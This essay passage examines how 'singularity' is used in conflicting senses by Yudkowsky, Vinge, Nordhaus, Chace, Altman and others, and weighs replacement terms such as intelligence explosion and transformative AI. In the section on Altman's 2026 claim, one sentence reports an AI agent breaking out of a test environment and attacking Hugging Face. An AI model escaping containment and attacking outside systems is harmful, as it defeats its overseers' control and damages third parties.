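Yudkowsky complained that people mash the three schools into "Singularity paste". He also thought most other definitions came with no argument. An old Extropian FAQ, for example, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it slows. He asked what would follow from that and why the moment would matter.

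He says that the event horizon is the original meaning of the word, but Vinge called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity and also relied on Good's feedback loop. Vinge therefore belongs to at least two of the schools, which is a weakness in the sorting.

### Nordhaus's three uses and Chace's fourth

Even Nordhaus, a careful economist, uses "singularity" in three senses in his 2015 paper. He introduces it as a boundary after which growth accelerates sharply. When he describes the computer scientists' view, it is the point at which people are "economically superfluous", because they make no difference to economic performance. When he sums up his tests, it is the date when growth passes 20 percent a year.

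His own model shows that these are different events. When growth passes 20 percent in his simulation, the economy would still lose about two thirds of its output if everyone stopped working, assuming the production function used earlier to illustrate the model.

The threshold also excludes his own "demand-side Singularity", which is driven by what consumers buy, because its growth has a ceiling that is well below 20 percent in his example.

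These shifts in meaning do not affect his equations, but they can mislead a reader who applies his conclusion that the singularity "is not near" to machines that could replace every worker. His tests, and the date he projected from them, concern only growth.

Calum Chace's *The Economic Singularity* (2016) uses the same phrase differently, to mean the point at which machines make most people unemployable. In Nordhaus's main simulation, everyone still has work and wages soar. Two forecasters could therefore agree on "an economic singularity by 2060" but disagree about whether an ordinary worker would then earn very high wages or none at all.

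### Has it begun?

*The Gentle Singularity* draws on all three of Yudkowsky's schools. Altman writes of an event horizon, a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and exponential progress along "one smooth curve". But a smooth exponential curve has no knee, and no point on it could serve as a horizon. Altman also forecasts what lies beyond the horizon, including systems that produce novel insights in 2026 and robots that do real-world tasks in 2027.

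The larval self-improvement Altman describes is researchers using AI to do AI research faster. He says this differs from a system that rewrites its own code without human help. In *Past the event horizon?*, Kahn (2025) nevertheless treated the horizon as the point at which AI begins to improve itself.

Altman gives another description of a singularity, in which wonders become routine and then "table stakes", the least that people expect. This explains well how people get used to technology, but it applies equally to electric light and air travel. By this description, someone born in the 1880s, like Nordmann's grandmother, would have lived through several singularities.

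When Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, reporters had to define the term themselves. ABC News defined it as the point at which AI can improve itself, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, as AI that surpasses humans. Elon Musk agreed that "We are in the Singularity", replying to a post about recent advances, including an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

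Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove the claim. He thought a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas people had given these models their task and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson may be right without contradicting Altman, since a system could help improve its successors, or outdo people at most tasks, without having independent goals.

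The confusion also affects accounts of the idea's history. Vinge held that nobody can predict technological progress after the singularity, but Quiroz-Gutierrez misattributes this view to Kurzweil.

In December, according to Sanders, Altman predicted that AI would make society far richer, although "GDP may go down". A shrinking economy would be the opposite of a singularity in Nordhaus's sense. Altman also said that governments would need to limit how intelligent models become relative to people, so that people could still understand and predict the future. Whether he is for or against the singularity depends on which meaning is intended, because he was looking forward to the abundance Kurzweil describes but hoping to avoid, or at least delay, the unknowable future Vinge described.

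### Two arguments that change the meaning midway

A common argument is that superhuman AI must be far off because economic growth is ordinary. The opening post of *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* asks whether Nordhaus's tests are a good check on predictions of when advanced AI will arrive. The common argument uses evidence about a singularity in Nordhaus's sense to draw a conclusion about one in Vinge's, so it needs the added premise that the economy would already look different if superhuman AI were close.

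The strength of the argument depends almost entirely on that added assumption. Suppose someone starts out thinking superhuman AI is equally likely to arrive within ten years or later. They think there is an 80 percent chance that today's economic figures would still look ordinary if it is coming within ten years, and a 95 percent chance if it is coming later. Seeing ordinary figures should then lower their estimate of an early arrival only from 50 to 46 percent. But if they think the figures would have only a 10 percent chance of looking ordinary before an early arrival, their estimate should fall to about 10 percent. GDP data cannot show which assumption is right.

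Recent events favour the weaker version. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis while American productivity growth was ordinary, so a machine can achieve a great intellectual feat before faster growth appears in national statistics. Sandberg thinks that data on past growth probably can't support or undermine theories of an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. That is fair for theories that begin with a new kind of machine, but less so for a gradual process like the one Nordhaus models.

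Fast growth does not imply superhuman minds either. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that an intelligence explosion and an economic speed-up are different theses. His example is Hanson's model of machine workers, in which the economy grows many times faster even though no machine is smarter than the smartest people.

Another argument is that because computing follows a smooth curve, we can date the arrival of an unknowable future. This combines Kurzweil's evidence with Vinge's conclusion. The two are consistent, because we can predict when something will arrive even if nobody can foresee its consequences, just as a ship's crew can calculate when they will reach an unmapped coast. Vinge dated his own Singularity largely from trends in hardware.

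The growth curve for computing power does not show that a powerful enough machine will have a superhuman mind, or that such a mind would make the future unknowable.

The argument is even weaker when a forecaster extends the curve past the point where machines match people. Kurzweil expects that to happen by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045, so his second date assumes sixteen years of fairly smooth progress. The strong event-horizon claim implies that we should not trust a forecast for those years, and the strong explosion claim implies that the Singularity should come well before 2045. Kurzweil can consistently reject both claims, but then 2045 is the date of very fast change, and he gives no reason to think the future becomes unknowable that year.

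### The case for keeping the word

One word may suit several events if each would cause the next. Cheaper computing could make superhuman machines possible. Those machines could design better ones, their inventions could speed up the economy, and the resulting changes could make the future very hard to foresee. Historians likewise use "Industrial Revolution" for new machines, factory work and faster growth, which did not all arrive at once, and this misleads few readers.

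Historians can do this because the Industrial Revolution happened, so anyone can check which parts came together. Nobody can check this yet for the singularity, and any link in the chain could fail. If each of the four links had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would have a 24 percent chance. Calling the whole chain "the singularity" makes it easy to mistake the 70 percent chance of a single link for the chance of the whole chain.

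A speaker can also define the word and keep to the definition, as Chalmers did in his 2010 paper. He used it for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed or intelligence becomes infinite. He rejected both a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict sense, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. With the meaning fixed, critics can attack his premises one at a time.

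*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* uses the word in the same way and defends a moderate claim. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could soon change AI systems in ways that matter for safety. Refuting the infinite version would not refute this claim.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* uses the word in two senses, even though it notes that the many definitions cause confusion and sets out to give its own. Its opening sentence equates the Singularity with the creation of artificial general intelligence, which usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. The definition a few lines later requires a radical break in human history, triggered by AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than people. Creating a machine that only equalled people would therefore count as the Singularity under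 the opening sentence but not under the later definition.

Some critics reject the word "singularity" because nothing real becomes infinite. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* says Vinge took the word from mathematics, where a growth rate goes to infinity. If so, the objection is natural. Some economists have held growth equations to a similar standard. Hakenes and Irmen, whom Sandberg discusses, accepted an equation only if knowledge never becomes infinite at a definite date and never starts from zero at a definite date in the past. Among equations of the form dx/dt = x^p, only exponential growth (p = 1) meets both conditions.

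Sandberg replies that no model has to hold for all time. The slow curve with p = 0.5 shows why he is right. Followed backwards from its starting value of 1, it reaches zero after two units of time, but that is no reason to distrust it as a description of growth since then.

An infinity in an equation can be a useful warning that something must change before the date, but it does not show what will change. The population curve that pointed to 2026 failed around 1970. Population growth then slowed, without a leap or the appearance of superhuman minds.

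### What could replace it

Both believers and sceptics have called for the word "singularity" to be dropped. In *Against The Singularity*, Tyler complains that it is "overloaded with multiple contradictory meanings". He also argues that machines will overtake people gradually, because people differ widely in intelligence and machines are already far ahead at some tasks and behind at others. He expects that nobody will ever look back and name the date on which the singularity occurred. This is a good argument against a single date, but a gradual transition could still be enormous.

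Dvorsky and Naam began on opposite sides in *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*. Naam, a novelist, thought smarter-than-human machines were possible but much further off than enthusiasts believe. He objected that being twice as smart as a person would not let a machine become infinitely smart. Dvorsky, a futurist who expects superintelligence, answered that nobody had claimed it would. Once they agreed to use more specific terms, they could argue about points they disagreed on, such as whether machines could improve themselves quickly.

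AI safety researchers have largely made the change. According to AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the field, people working on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend no longer use "singularity" much. New terms will not resolve every dispute, though. Ugar (2025), in *On the “bullshit” of the intelligent explosion and singularity discourse*, dismisses the singularity, the intelligence explosion and superintelligence together as hype that distracts ethicists from present harms such as algorithmic bias. Ugar may be right about how ethicists should spend their time, but that would not show that any of the three is impossible.

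Tyler prefers Good's "intelligence explosion" as a replacement for "singularity". The term identifies a cause, so people who use it know to look at how well AI systems improve their successors. But it leaves out the economy, the limits of prediction, and any superhuman mind that people build step by step without a feedback loop. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement by human engineers might produce a large enough leap before self-improvement takes over.

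"Explosion" also suggests a speed that the feedback loop does not guarantee. Yudkowsky compares the loop with the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a few of the neutrons appeared only after a delay. Without that delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI system's improvements could also sustain themselves for years without a surge if each round needed slow experiments or new chip factories. People can indicate the speed of a "takeoff" by calling it hard or soft, but the term does not specify what is taking off.

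Economists can say "explosive growth", which is measurable, but the term leaves out everything outside measured output, including Altman's rich society with a falling GDP. It also already has two meanings. In a 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson used it for growth above 30 percent a year. In his 2026 paper with Halperin and others, growth is explosive if the feedback is strong enough to keep it accelerating. Hanson's machine economy, which grows at a steady 45 percent a year, meets only the 2021 definition, while an economy that grows by 2 percent a year now but accelerates until output becomes infinite in 500 years meets only the 2026 one.

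"Transformative AI" is the broadest of the three. Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not require a feedback loop, a superhuman mind or a particular growth rate, so people who disagree about these can still use it to discuss how to prepare. For the same reason, it does not specify how fast the change will come or whether anyone could predict what follows. It also provides no way to recognise the transition early. Farming took millennia to spread, and people living through its first centuries could not have known how large a change it would be.
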